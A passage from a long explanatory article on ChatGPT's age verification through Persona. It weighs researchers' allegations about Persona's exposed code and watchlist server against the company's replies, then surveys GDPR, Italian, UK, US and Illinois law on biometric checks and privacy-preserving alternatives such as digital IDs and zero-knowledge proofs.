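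Song says the software makes this comparison only if the customer has chosen the feature, the person has consented to biometric processing, and the person's other details already match an entry on the list. On this account, Persona would compare a man's selfie with a minister's photo only if, say, the two shared a name and a birth date, and would not compare the selfie with every politician's photo.

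He also explains that the feature exists because a photo can quickly settle whether a match is real. More than 99 per cent of the matches that Persona's lists produce are false, and the 20 most troublesome entries on the sanctions and warning lists cause over 40 per cent of all false matches. People wrongly flagged because their details are similar to those of someone on a list may have to clear their name again at every bank they join.

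Song says the feature "can never hurt" anyone. That is true only if businesses use a weak resemblance to clear people and never treat a strong resemblance as proof, but Persona leaves those decisions to its customers.

Song says OpenAI doesn't use biometrics for watchlists and doesn't use the product for politically exposed persons at all. That denial would also cover the age check. Outsiders can confirm that the feature exists but not that it is off for OpenAI. Still, the researchers stated as fact that it was on, and they could not have learned that from front-end code.

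### Reports to financial-crime authorities

The files include tools for sending suspicious activity reports to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, and similar reports to FINTRAC, its Canadian counterpart. DL News' *OpenAI KYC provider accused of sharing users’ crypto addresses with federal agencies* reported the researchers' allegation that Persona passes on the data of people who verify their identity for OpenAI.

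Song replied that no data processed for OpenAI goes to either agency through Persona. He said financial institutions use the tools and need their own filing credentials, which neither Persona nor most of its customers have. The files fit this account. They include a form for filing reports, which shows that a bank employee could send one but doesn't show that ChatGPT selfies are transferred automatically.

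Several specialists told DL News that the research looked credible. The only one it quotes by name, the pseudonymous researcher Tanuki42, said anyone could verify that the government domains existed and that Persona very probably ran them on dedicated machines. Tanuki42 added that it was unclear what the platform was for or who used it, and so didn't endorse the claim that OpenAI users' data reached the government.

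The researchers had also found that users of the software could tag reports with "intelligence programme codenames". Two of these refer to Canadian programmes, Project Legion against cannabis-related money laundering and Project Shadow against child sexual abuse material. Song denied any connection with them in a signed statement, which Celeste posted without the emails that explained it. Some readers took the names as evidence of secret ties to the US government. Celeste later called this "my mistake".

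### Onyx, Palantir and federal contracts

The test site shared its name with Fivecast ONYX, a surveillance product that the US immigration agency ICE bought for $4.2 million in 2023. Persona says an engineer named the site after Onix, a Pokémon made of boulders, because the new system would link several machines. Song sent screenshots of internal messages as evidence, but Celeste pointed out that staff could have written them afterwards. The shared name is still probably a coincidence, mainly because the researchers found no reference to ICE, Fivecast or immigration enforcement anywhere in the files.

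The connection with Palantir is also weak. In an early email, Celeste wrote that Palantir was an investor in Persona. The investor is actually Founders Fund, which Peter Thiel co-founded, as he did Palantir. Song says that Persona doesn't work with Palantir or ICE and doesn't interact with Thiel. Celeste later drew the distinction correctly, writing that the fund's money doesn't give Palantir access to Persona's systems. People may reasonably object to a company because of who profits from it, but that is different from claiming that Palantir can see their passports.

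Song also said that Persona didn't work with any federal agency. This is one of the few denials that outsiders can partly check, because the US government publishes its contracts. L33tz reported that Persona didn't appear to hold any, but a search of published contracts could miss work that Persona did as another company's subcontractor.

The denial may also be out of date. *Persona’s FedRAMP® Authorized status expands fraud prevention and identity verification options* (Chang, 2025) reports that by October 2025 FedRAMP, the federal programme that assesses the security of cloud services, had authorised Persona's government platform at its lowest level. FedRAMP raised the authorisation to "Moderate" on 10 April 2026, which makes more government contracts possible, according to Biometric Update's *Persona awarded FedRAMP Moderate Authorization status*.

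In February, Song said the federal contracts Persona was seeking were only for securing employees' accounts. By May, Persona (2026) was also offering agencies a way to verify "constituents". The same page lists OpenAI as a customer, so the February reports evidently hadn't ended that relationship.

### The server named after OpenAI

The server's address is openai-watchlistdb.withpersona.com. It isn't part of the test site, and the researchers learned of it from public records without ever seeing its code. Websites need digital certificates to encrypt their traffic, and the organisations that issue these certificates record them in public logs that anyone can search by name. The logs show certificates for this address from November 2023 onwards, renewed every 60 to 90 days for 27 months. The researchers also found that the server had its own fixed address on Google's cloud, separate from Persona's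 shared systems.

They inferred from the name and the isolation that OpenAI was building its own watchlist. They wrote that the company had moved on to "creating the watchlist of all users themselves", as L33tz reported. The certificates can't support that inference, because they show how long a server has existed but not what it holds.

Song took two days to address the server because, he said, any statement about a customer has to be reviewed first. He said the server runs a copy of Persona's sanctions-screening product that only OpenAI uses. The product compares a person's name, birth date and country with public sanctions and warning lists, mainly those of the US Treasury. According to Song, the separate server helps the product handle OpenAI's scale, stores nothing sent to it, and runs software that contains no reference to biometrics.

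Celeste considered that last statement the strongest in the correspondence, because anyone who obtained the software could disprove it if it were false. For now, nobody outside the company can test it. A server looks the same from the internet whether or not it stores data, and it needs new certificates either way. Song put his answers in writing, knowing that Celeste would publish them, and had Persona's lawyers draw up a signed statement to back his emails. Lying would have serious consequences for him, so his answers are more credible, but they remain unverified.

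His account, even if entirely true, covers only Persona's part of the process. The server returns possible matches to OpenAI, which could store them for years even if the server itself stores nothing. Song was also asked what happens to users whom the screening rejects, and replied that Persona's customers control retention and make their own decisions. OpenAI did not immediately respond to DL News's request for comment.

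The screening may reach far more people than the age check does. Song wrote that businesses often run such screens on "unverified profiles", meaning people who have shown no ID. According to a Persona case study that the researchers quoted, OpenAI "screens millions monthly", nearly all of them "behind the scenes". If that refers to ordinary ChatGPT accounts, users could be screened without ever hearing of Persona. Celeste objected that the screening began about 18 months before OpenAI told users of any identity verification. That objection applies even if the server works exactly as Song describes.

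### Does any of this affect the age check?

The Canadian student described earlier verifies her age with a selfie and then a passport. Nothing in the February material shows that Persona compares her face with politicians' faces or reports her to a financial authority, and Song has denied that Persona does either with any of OpenAI's data. The server named after OpenAI was running more than two years before OpenAI launched age prediction, so it was hardly built for age prediction.

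One possible link is the birth date, which OpenAI receives from Persona after an ID check and which is one of the three details that the sanctions screening uses. If the student gave a false date when she signed up, the correct one could change her result in a later screening. Neither company has said whether OpenAI uses the date in this way.

The student also can't find out which of the optional checks Persona runs on her selfie and passport. Celeste sent Persona 18 questions and, by the end of the correspondence, counted six as answered, three as partly answered and nine as unanswered. "Answered" means only that Song replied. His replies mostly concern OpenAI's server and the onyx site, while many of the open questions are about how Persona treats anyone who submits a selfie.

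| Open question | Reply so far | What it could mean for an adult |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a face a "suspicious entity"? | None | A refusal that nobody can explain |
| What do the "experimental model" checks on selfies and IDs do? | None | An undisclosed model may influence the result |
| How often does the liveness check wrongly label people "High Risk"? | None | An unknown number of wrongly refused adults |
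| Can the police obtain data on people who are refused? | Song discussed retention but not access | Uncertainty about access until the data are deleted |
| What can the AI assistant in Persona's software read? | Song said it is a productivity tool | Another system may handle the details of an ID |
| Do users learn the full range of checks? | Song disputed how the researchers described the checks | Consent without a complete list |

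The first three matter only if OpenAI has turned those checks on. According to L33tz, the AI assistant runs on an OpenAI model, but the researchers found no sign in the code that personal data flowed to OpenAI. The other unanswered questions are about topics such as the government platform, an Illinois law on biometric data, and why the software blocks Ukraine alongside countries under US sanctions.

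OpenAI could settle most of this by publishing a list of the checks it uses. Cheats could learn something from the list, so the company might reasonably leave out the details of its fraud detection. But it could say whether an age check involves any watchlist, outside database or face comparison beyond the one with the ID, since that would do little to help a teenager pass with a borrowed driver's licence.

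### Persona's own review, and what followed

Persona took the onyx site offline 24 minutes after its security team heard of the researchers' post, and about three hours after the post appeared. Harris published the incident review eight days later. He maintains that the exposure put no customer data at risk, and mostly blames the organisation. Persona had no clear rule about source maps on test sites, and no system to alert it when one became public. He writes that its engineers correctly judged that the files held no passwords, but didn't consider how the exposure would look to outsiders.

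Persona has since banned public source maps and said it was adding a filter to block requests for them. It also promised stricter settings for test sites and plain names for public addresses. These are sensible fixes for the fault the researchers found, but users can't learn anything about OpenAI's settings from them.

The researchers found a reference to encryption keys next to a programmer's comment about "depending on obfuscation", which could mean that Persona protected something only by making it hard to read. Harris writes that the front end contains no secrets and that obfuscation isn't Persona's main defence, but he doesn't mention the comment, so the review leaves its meaning unresolved.

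He promised to update the review when the researchers published a third part, and Celeste said one would follow if Persona dealt with the remaining questions. No third part seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The main outside assessment since that review was for the FedRAMP authorisation in April. It provides evidence about Persona's security practices, but it covers the government platform. Neither OpenAI nor Persona has published an audit of the sanctions server or of the ChatGPT age check.

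The original post named Persona employees whose names appeared in the code, including recent graduates and interns, and some of them received violent threats. Song asked Celeste to take the names down. Celeste did so, but said the threats were the reason, not his request.

### Why Discord dropped Persona

Discord says it decided against Persona because Persona did not estimate ages from faces entirely on the user's device. In Discord's *Getting Global Age Assurance Right*, its technology chief, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, writes that the company set this requirement after testing Persona in the UK in January, and that Persona "did not meet that bar". Discord announced the decision on the day the researchers published, which made the exposure look like the reason, but both companies told Gioino that the trial had already ended by then.

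Discord was under heavy public pressure and had reason to present the decision as a matter of principle. Song says that Persona offers on-device age checks and had been open with Discord about their limitations. Both accounts could be true if the version Discord tested sent pictures to Persona, or if the on-device version didn't work well enough. ChatGPT's check would probably also fail Discord's standard, since Persona describes sending selfies to its servers for analysis.

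Discord was cautious partly because of an earlier theft. In October 2025 it disclosed that someone had broken into the customer-support system it used with a contractor, 5CA, and tried to extort money. About 70,000 users may have had photos of their IDs exposed, according to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025). The thief may also have obtained names, email addresses, IP addresses and messages to support staff.

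The hackers behind the Discord breach, which did not involve Persona, claimed to have more than two million ID photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. Discord says they inflated the number to extort money. 5CA denies that anyone compromised its systems, according to BeyondMachines (2025), but the attackers say they got in through a support agent's account.

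The two incidents are easy to confuse because both involve Discord, a contractor and age checks. In the 5CA case, criminals obtained pictures of people's documents, which they can use for fraud and the owners can't easily replace, whereas in the Persona case the public could read program code. The Persona exposure gave ChatGPT users no reason to replace a passport or watch a bank account. It is still weak evidence that Persona is careless, since a company that forgets to close off a test site might make a worse mistake elsewhere.

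Techdirt's *Hackers Expose The Massive Surveillance Stack Hiding Inside Your “Age Verification” Check* (2026) argues that compulsory age checks create central stores of biometric data that "will inevitably be breached". The Persona exposure doesn't support this, because nobody accessed such a store. The Discord theft supports a narrower claim, that IDs kept by companies get stolen.

The number of IDs a company can lose at once depends on how long it keeps them. If Persona received 10,000 IDs a day for OpenAI (an invented number) and deleted each after seven days, a thief could take about 70,000 at once, as many as Discord says it lost. If Persona kept them for a year, the thief could take 3.65 million.

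The IDs stolen from Discord came from people who had appealed a decision about their age by sending documents to support staff, whose ticketing system wasn't a dedicated age-checking service. OpenAI's instructions don't currently offer wrongly refused adults a human review of other evidence. That is hard on someone with no other way to pass, but it should also keep more IDs out of support tickets. An adult who contacts OpenAI after a failed check is safer not attaching a picture of a passport, since OpenAI's seven-day promise covers uploads for the age check and may not extend to an email.

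## What does the law require of these checks?

For most countries, OpenAI has not cited any law that requires adults to prove their age to use ChatGPT. Adults there need the Persona check only to leave the teenage version. Italy is the only country OpenAI names where the check is compulsory. OpenAI attributes this to "legal requirements" without naming a law or a regulator's order. The most likely source is an April 2023 order from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante.

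### The Italian order

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats. The Garante investigated and objected, among other things, that OpenAI set a minimum age of 13 but had no filter to enforce it. On 30 March it temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. On 11 April it suspended the ban, subject to nine conditions, which the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) restates.

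Two of the conditions concerned age. OpenAI had to ask all users in Italy for their age when it reopened the service, and by 30 September it had to have a verification system that would keep out children under 13 and older minors who lacked a parent's permission. In May OpenAI suggested five methods, including Italy's public digital identity system and credit card checks. The Garante replied that the choice was OpenAI's. The day before the deadline, OpenAI told the Garante that it had chosen Yoti, whose checks some users later struggled with.

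In Italy, OpenAI currently has adults verify themselves and requires a parent or guardian for users aged 13 to 17, which closely matches the order. The procedure matches Italy's artificial intelligence law of September 2025 less closely, because that law requires parental consent only for children under 14. OpenAI may be relying on both the order and the law.

The Garante went further in November 2024, when it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. Among other things, it found that OpenAI had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, by launching ChatGPT without a system to verify ages. OpenAI challenged the decision in court, and in March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement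 in Europe* (2026), the Garante later removed the decision from its website.

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's civil court, annulled the decision because the wrong authority had made it. Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU normally answers to the regulator in the country of its main establishment. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante notified OpenAI of its charges. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The court disagreed, holding that a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the change happens before the final decision.

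The court decided only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds. It did not reach the ground about age verification, so it neither endorsed nor rejected the Garante's view that the GDPR itself required OpenAI to verify ages. It also did not annul the Garante's April 2023 order, made ten months before Ireland took over. The court's reasoning about jurisdiction gives no obvious ground for challenging an order made then, and OpenAI was still enforcing the Italian deadline in November 2026.

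### Rules in other places

EU law has no general duty to verify the ages of chatbot users. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to protect minors, but it defines a platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, which a private chat with ChatGPT doesn't do. In May 2026, OpenAI asked European lawmakers to make a protective default compulsory, which also suggests that no such duty existed then.

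Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 sets a stricter standard for a narrower group of services. It requires "highly effective" age checks on sites that carry pornography and on services that let users share certain other harmful material, such as posts encouraging suicide. The regulator, Ofcom, says facial age estimation and photo ID matching could meet that standard, but not a typed birth date. As passed, the act covers a chatbot only if it has certain features, such as letting users share content with each other, searching the web or producing pornography. Because ChatGPT can search the web, it probably falls under the act's duties for search services, which are lighter.

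Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s doesn't cover ChatGPT. Industry codes that took effect there in March 2026 do apply to AI chatbots, but they tie age checks to sexual and other restricted material, so a company that keeps such material out of its chatbot has less need to check anyone's age.

In the United States, the rules vary by state. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, which could include ChatGPT. It requires extra protections for users the operator "knows" to be minors, but doesn't require the operator to find out who is one. *Age Verification Florida* (2026), a blog post by the face-recognition vendor CaraComp, says that more than a dozen states have laws on how conversational AI treats users, and that state legislators introduced nearly 300 bills on children's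 online safety in 2026.

These laws give OpenAI reasons to distinguish adults from minors and to keep sexual material away from anyone whose age it is unsure of. None of them clearly requires the Canadian student, or an adult like her in London or Los Angeles, to show Persona a passport before using the ordinary adult version of ChatGPT.

### Florida's attempt to bar minors

A court order could change that in Florida. The state sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, alleging that the free version of ChatGPT "has no gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever", according to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI had been running age prediction for five months by then and cited the tool in its reply, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. The allegation is fair only in that new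 users in Florida don't have to prove their age before starting a chat.

In September a federal judge sent Florida's suit against OpenAI back to the state courts (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the circuit court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction. The injunction would bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from collecting the data of children under 13 without parental consent (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). It would also stop the company from developing new models without independent safeguards. Walker and Lotz, in *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT* (2026), describe the dispute as a test of how far states can restrict AI companies. No ruling had been reported by early December.

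If the court granted Florida's request to bar minors from ChatGPT, misclassified adults there would be worse off than they are now. They would have no teenage version to fall back on, and OpenAI would presumably lock them out until they proved their age. Adults whom the model classifies correctly might also have to verify, because OpenAI can't enforce a complete ban with a model that misses some teenagers. News reports of the motion don't say what standard of proof Florida wants.

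OpenAI would have a serious free-speech objection to a law requiring age checks for ChatGPT. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court allowed Texas to require age checks on pornography sites, but that case concerned material that states may keep from minors. A 15-year-old can legally read most of what ChatGPT writes.

### Who answers for the data?

Under the GDPR, OpenAI is the controller of the age check because it decides why and how to check ages. Persona is its processor. Both companies' privacy policies describe the relationship this way. A user in Milan who believes Persona mishandled her passport can therefore hold OpenAI responsible, and her complaint would probably end up with the Irish regulator. But a processor that uses the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use. If Persona trained its own software on ChatGPT users' selfies, which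 it says it doesn't do, it would be directly responsible for that.

The GDPR's data minimisation rule also limits a controller to the data it needs for its purpose. OpenAI could defend asking for a selfie as well as an ID, since the selfie helps catch people who borrow someone else's document. Receiving an adult's full birth date is harder to justify, and OpenAI has given no reason for it.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone, if they have legal or "similarly significant" effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only if it needs them for a contract with that person, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can also ask for a human to review the decision. In *SCHUFA*, a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself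 count as the decision if another company relies on it heavily. By the same logic, OpenAI couldn't avoid Article 22 just because Persona produces the age estimate.

Article 22 applies only if the effect is significant enough, which is difficult to judge. Losing romantic role play and getting homework reminders are probably not significant enough. An adult in Italy who keeps failing the compulsory check could lose their account, which is a stronger case. OpenAI usually relies on its "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for age prediction, but these are not among the exceptions in Article 22. If a court found the effects of a wrong prediction significant, OpenAI would need a different legal basis and would probably have to offer human review.

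### Is an estimated age biometric data?

The GDPR gives extra protection to some biometric data. Article 4(14) defines biometric data as data that result from technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural traits and that allow or confirm their unique identification. Article 9 generally forbids processing such data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. This stricter rule therefore applies only when a company uses the data to identify someone, not whenever the data could identify them.

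A photo of a face is personal data but isn't automatically biometric data. Age estimation is hard to classify because a neural network turns the photo into long lists of numbers, which might describe the face well enough to recognise its owner, even if they exist for only a few milliseconds. Marshalkin (2026), in *Position*, argues that they don't, and that age estimation therefore isn't biometric processing. Marshalkin discloses working for Sumsub, a company that sells age estimation.

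Marshalkin tested whether 14 models could be used to tell if two pictures showed the same person, which they weren't designed for. Most were built to estimate age or other facial traits. He measured how similar the numbers that each model produced for the two pictures were. He then set the cut-off so that only 1 per cent of pairs showing different people counted as a match, and measured how many pairs showing the same person the model missed. The table gives results for the easiest of his three sets of photographs. For the last column, he trained an extra component to extract identity from the model's numbers.

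| Model | Same-person pairs missed, 1% false matches | Missed, 0.01% false matches | Missed after extra training, 1% false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace (face recognition) | 0.23% | 0.3% | not applicable |
| Sumsub's age estimator | 27% | 64% | 2% |
| FairFace (age, sex and race) | 57% | 86% | 20% |
| SSR-Net (age) | 95% | 99% | 81% |

US government guidelines for checking identities recommend missing fewer than 5 per cent of genuine pairs (two photographs of the same person) while allowing at most 0.01 per cent false matches. All the age estimators fell far short of this standard. On harder photographs, taken up to 30 years apart, they missed 96 to 98 per cent of genuine pairs even when more false matches were allowed. Marshalkin concludes that these models cannot identify anyone and perform "at or near chance".

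That is true of SSR-Net but not of Sumsub's own model. At the looser setting, Sumsub's model recognised 73 per cent of genuine pairs, compared with the 1 per cent expected from random guessing. It would still be of little use for finding a stranger in a database of a million faces, because it would return about 10,000 wrong matches. But among 50 colleagues it would usually find the right person, with about 0.5 wrong matches on average. Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, excludes such small, known groups from the test, which helps Marshalkin's case. But the GDPR doesn't require data to meet a border-control standard before they count as allowing identification.

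The extra training cut the misses of Sumsub's model from 27 to 2 per cent, so much of the information needed to recognise a face was present in the numbers. This result is harder for Marshalkin to answer. He replies that a retrained system is a new system, and that by this logic every photograph would be biometric data, since software can extract an identity from it too. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the GDPR exempts ordinary photographs on the ground that they haven't been through the relevant technical processing, whereas the numbers inside an age estimator are the product of technical processing. It is still fair to say that Persona wouldn't be identifying anyone unless someone built and used the extra component.

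Regulators have not settled whether the stricter rules for biometric data cover age estimation from selfies. In 2022 the ICO examined Yoti's age estimation and concluded that it fell outside those rules because nobody was using it to identify people. The ICO left open whether the data were biometric. In its 2024 guidance, it says data may be biometric if they can identify someone, regardless of the company's intent or how briefly the data exist. The European Data Protection Board wrote in its guidelines on video devices that software that only sorts people by traits such as age falls outside Article 9, though Marshalkin reports that some national authorities now read this more narrowly.

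For ChatGPT users in Europe, whether Article 9 applies probably depends on why Persona processes the selfie. If the only purpose is to estimate an age, Article 9 shouldn't apply, even if the numbers could identify the person. But Persona also sells checks that look for the same face on other accounts, and if OpenAI has turned one on for selfies, the purpose is no longer just to estimate an age. Marshalkin's experiment didn't include Persona's or Paravision's model. He accepts that an estimator built on top of a face-recognition model would retain identity information, but says that no deployed product works that way. Paravision also makes face-recognition software, and neither company has published enough about its estimator to confirm or refute his claim.

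An age check can be unlawful even if Article 9 doesn't apply to it. In July 2025 the French regulator, CNIL, found that cameras estimating customers' ages in tobacco shops were neither necessary nor proportionate, without deciding whether the data were biometric. Those cameras scanned everyone who came in, while a ChatGPT user starts the check herself. That difference helps OpenAI less in Italy, where she has to take the check to keep her account.

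### Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers any "scan of hand or face geometry" and excludes photographs. A company must publish a retention policy, tell people in writing what it collects and why, and get their written consent first. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. The act doesn't distinguish controllers from processors the way the GDPR does, so an Illinois user could sue Persona as well as OpenAI.

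Persona's term "facial geometry" is uncomfortably close to the wording of the act. The act requires companies to destroy biometric data once the data have served their purpose, or within three years of the person's "last interaction" with the company, whichever comes first. Persona's privacy policy uses the same period and nearly the same phrase for identity verification, so the three years are probably a legal maximum that Persona copied. If so, the policy gives little indication of how long Persona normally keeps facial data.

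Marshalkin writes that courts have consistently applied the act to facial measurements taken from photographs, whatever the purpose. He gives the example of *Sosa v. Onfido* (2022), in which a federal court let a claim against one of Persona's competitors go ahead. Onfido's software had compared users' selfies with their IDs, so the case is closer to ChatGPT's ID check than to a selfie used only to estimate age.

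But in at least one important case, *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court in California held that the "face signatures" Facebook created from photos of non-users weren't covered because they couldn't identify anyone. Evidence like Marshalkin's could help Persona defend the selfie-only check in a court that followed *Zellmer*, but it would make little difference in one that looked only at whether the software had scanned a face's geometry. The safe course for Persona is to get written consent from everyone, and its privacy policy refers to consent for these scans.

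### When the face is matched to an ID

Marshalkin's argument doesn't extend to users who upload an ID with a selfie. Persona compares facial measurements from the two images to confirm the user's identity, so the measurements have to be good enough to do that. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on facial recognition treat both this one-to-one comparison and a search through a database as special-category processing. Deleting the measurements immediately, as Persona does by default, reduces the risk, but they still count as special-category data. An adult who can't take a selfie and sends only an ID avoids the face match and most of the legal problem it creates.

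OpenAI therefore needs an exception to Article 9 for the face match, and the obvious one is explicit consent. Under the GDPR, consent counts only if the person can refuse without suffering for it. An adult in France or Germany can refuse and keep using the teenage version, which is a fairly good alternative. In Italy, refusing means losing access to the account, so consent there is much less free. OpenAI could instead rely on the substantial public interest exception, but that needs a basis in EU or national law, and it is doubtful whether a regulator's 2023 order that left the method to OpenAI would be enough.

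## Could adults prove their age with less personal data?

Some adults could, because a digital ID on a recent phone can prove to a website that they are over 18 without revealing their face, name or birth date. But OpenAI's instructions for ChatGPT don't mention this option, and most people don't yet have such an ID. The other alternatives to Persona's check work only in certain countries, rely on a different personal detail, or are easy for a teenager to borrow from an adult.

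*Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026), a report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, judges each method by its accuracy, its resistance to cheating, how many eligible people can use it and how much it reveals about them. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) rates methods by effectiveness, side effects and public acceptance. Both sets of ratings are expert judgements based on existing evidence, as neither team ran its own tests.

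### A selfie that stays on the phone

Persona sends selfies to its servers, but age-estimation software can also run on the user's phone and send only the result, so neither Persona nor OpenAI would receive the picture. Lueks and colleagues prefer this to a live check by an outside company because a phone already has access to plenty of data about its owner.

But OpenAI would have to trust a result from a device the user controls. A teenager could alter the software or feed it a video of an older face. iPhones and certified Android phones can confirm that an app is running unmodified, but web browsers can't, so a laptop user might have to switch to a phone. Persona's check is also exposed to fake video in a browser. Persona can at least examine the picture for signs of forgery, but Rescorla and colleagues estimate that the best commercial detector misses about 30 per cent of fake still images.

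Running the software on a phone also doesn't make the estimate more accurate, so the 22-year-old Canadian student could still fail.

### Cards, phone numbers and email addresses

One student subscriber whom ChatGPT took for a minor in 2025 asked why a credit card wasn't enough. In a card check, the user enters the card details, and the checker places a small charge and then cancels or refunds it. This is decent evidence of age in the United Kingdom, where only adults can get a credit card. It is much weaker evidence in the United States, where an adult can add a child to an account and some banks set no minimum age. Canadian minors can also be additional cardholders, so the student's card wouldn't prove much.

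Many adults don't have a credit card. According to Rescorla and colleagues, about 82 per cent of American adults had one in 2023 and about 68 per cent of British adults in 2025, but only 23 per cent of people in Greece in 2021. In a credit card check, the checker learns the card number and usually the postcode, and the payment companies learn that the cardholder is proving their age. Researchers found that Yoti's card check also revealed to its payment processor, Stripe, which service the person wanted to use. For someone who already pays for ChatGPT by card, the extra disclosure could be small, but the card may belong to a parent who is paying for a teenager's subscription.

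A phone check relies on a mainly British arrangement in which mobile operators block adult websites by default until a customer shows that they are 18. The checker texts a code to the user's phone to confirm the number, then asks the operator whether that customer has proved their age. The checker learns the phone number, and the operator learns which checker is asking. Adults who never had the block lifted can't use this method, and a teenager can pass by briefly borrowing a parent's phone.

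In an email check, the checker searches commercial and government records for signs that the address belongs to an adult, such as a utility bill or many years of use. VerifyMy, a company that sells such checks, tested 102,460 addresses in 2024. It reported wrongly accepting fewer than 1 per cent of minors, but in every age and sex group it failed to confirm at least 10 per cent of adults. OpenAI already has an email address for most accounts, so most users would have to provide little more information. But the checker would learn that the address belongs to a ChatGPT user and might store the result. Some companies scramble the addresses they store, but anyone with access to the database can scramble a known address in the same way and look for a match.

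A bank can confirm age more reliably, because it normally checks customers' identity when they open an account. The user logs in to the bank and allows it to tell the checker only that they are over 18. The checker learns which bank they use, and the bank learns who requested the check. About 4 per cent of American households have no bank account, and banks have little financial reason to build this service. Rescorla and colleagues also warn that people who get used to logging in to their bank from other websites are easier to trick with a fake login page.

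### An age signal from the phone

Apple, Google or another operating system maker could check a user's age once and pass an age band, such as "18 or over", to every app that needs it. California will require operating systems to provide such signals from 2027, and Texas and Utah have passed laws that give app stores a similar role. ChatGPT would receive only the age band. The operating system's maker would learn the user's age, but it wouldn't need to know which apps used the age band.

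An age signal's reliability depends on the evidence behind it. Ma, Dumaru and colleagues (2026), in *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem*, point out that one "over 18" signal may rest on a payment or facial check and another on a birth date that the user typed in. The Californian and Texan laws don't require the signal to include its source, though the platforms' existing interfaces already report it. OpenAI would need to know the source, because it doesn't let a stated birth date override its prediction and would have little reason to accept the same unchecked date from a phone.

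People with older phones might get no age signal, and those who use ChatGPT on a computer are harder to cover. An adult can also set up a phone and hand it to a child. Lueks and colleagues still recommend checks on the device, but acknowledge that these checks give Apple and Google more market power.

### A reusable token

A reusable token lets someone prove their age once and use the result on other sites. Yoti can store a signed record in the user's browser, which other websites can accept without another selfie. AgeKey, which Meta and Snap have said they will use, ties the result to a passkey, a login that people can unlock with their fingerprint or face. A separate server stores the result, so the age-checking company can't use the passkey to follow someone from site to site unless it and the server's operator combine their records.

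A token is only as reliable as the original check. Yoti deals with this by letting each service choose which kinds of check it accepts. If OpenAI accepted tokens, an adult who had already shown an ID to another service could avoid sending it to Persona, but someone without an ID would still need another way to get a token.

### Proving "over 18" with a digital ID

Digital IDs can reveal less than any of these methods while giving a surer result. Suppose the student had a digital driving licence and OpenAI accepted it. The check would work like this:

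1. **Issuer.** The licensing agency confirms her identity and creates a digital licence. It protects each detail separately, including a line that says only "over 18", and signs the licence with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only the agency can produce it.
2. **Wallet.** An app on her phone stores the signed licence. A protected chip holds a second secret key that is tied to the licence and very hard to copy to another phone.
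3. **Request.** The website requests the "over 18" line. Her phone displays the request, and she approves it with her face, fingerprint or passcode.
4. **Answer.** The wallet sends that line, the agency's signature and proof that the phone holds the second key. Her name, address and birth date stay hidden.
5. **Check.** The website uses the public keys to confirm that the licence is genuine and belongs to that phone.

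Websites may be able to recognise the licence even when her name is hidden, because the agency's signature is the same each time. If she shows "over 18" to a gambling site and her name to an airline, the two companies could compare signatures and work out who the gambler is.

Under Apple's approach, each wallet gets a batch of licences with different signatures and uses each one once. Websites can't link the licences to each other, but the agency that issued them knows who received each one. A government that obtained the gambling site's records could therefore still identify its visitors.

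A *zero-knowledge proof* prevents this too. It is a calculation that convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Call the signed licence *C*, and let *S* be the phone's own signature on a fresh challenge from the website. The wallet sends neither of them. It sends a proof of this statement:

*I know a C and an S such that the agency's signature on C is valid, C says "over 18", and S was made with the phone key that belongs to C.*

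The wallet creates a new proof for each visit, and the proof includes nothing that would identify the licence. Even if the agency and the website pooled their records, they couldn't use it to find out who she was. (Her internet address or her login might still give her away.)

Lueks and colleagues want lawmakers to require these protections explicitly, since a phrase such as "privacy by design" can also describe much weaker systems. Their example is the EU's "mini wallet", an age-checking app that didn't guarantee that a user's visits couldn't be linked. Five member states were piloting it in March 2026.

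An ordinary digital licence, without a zero-knowledge proof, would provide most of the benefit for ChatGPT users. It would keep the student's selfie and passport away from Persona and her birth date away from OpenAI. She is logged in, so OpenAI can connect her visits anyway, and she needs to prove her age only once. Adding zero-knowledge proofs would also ensure that the licensing agency could never learn from the proof that she uses ChatGPT, but that protection matters more on a pornography site that people visit without an account.

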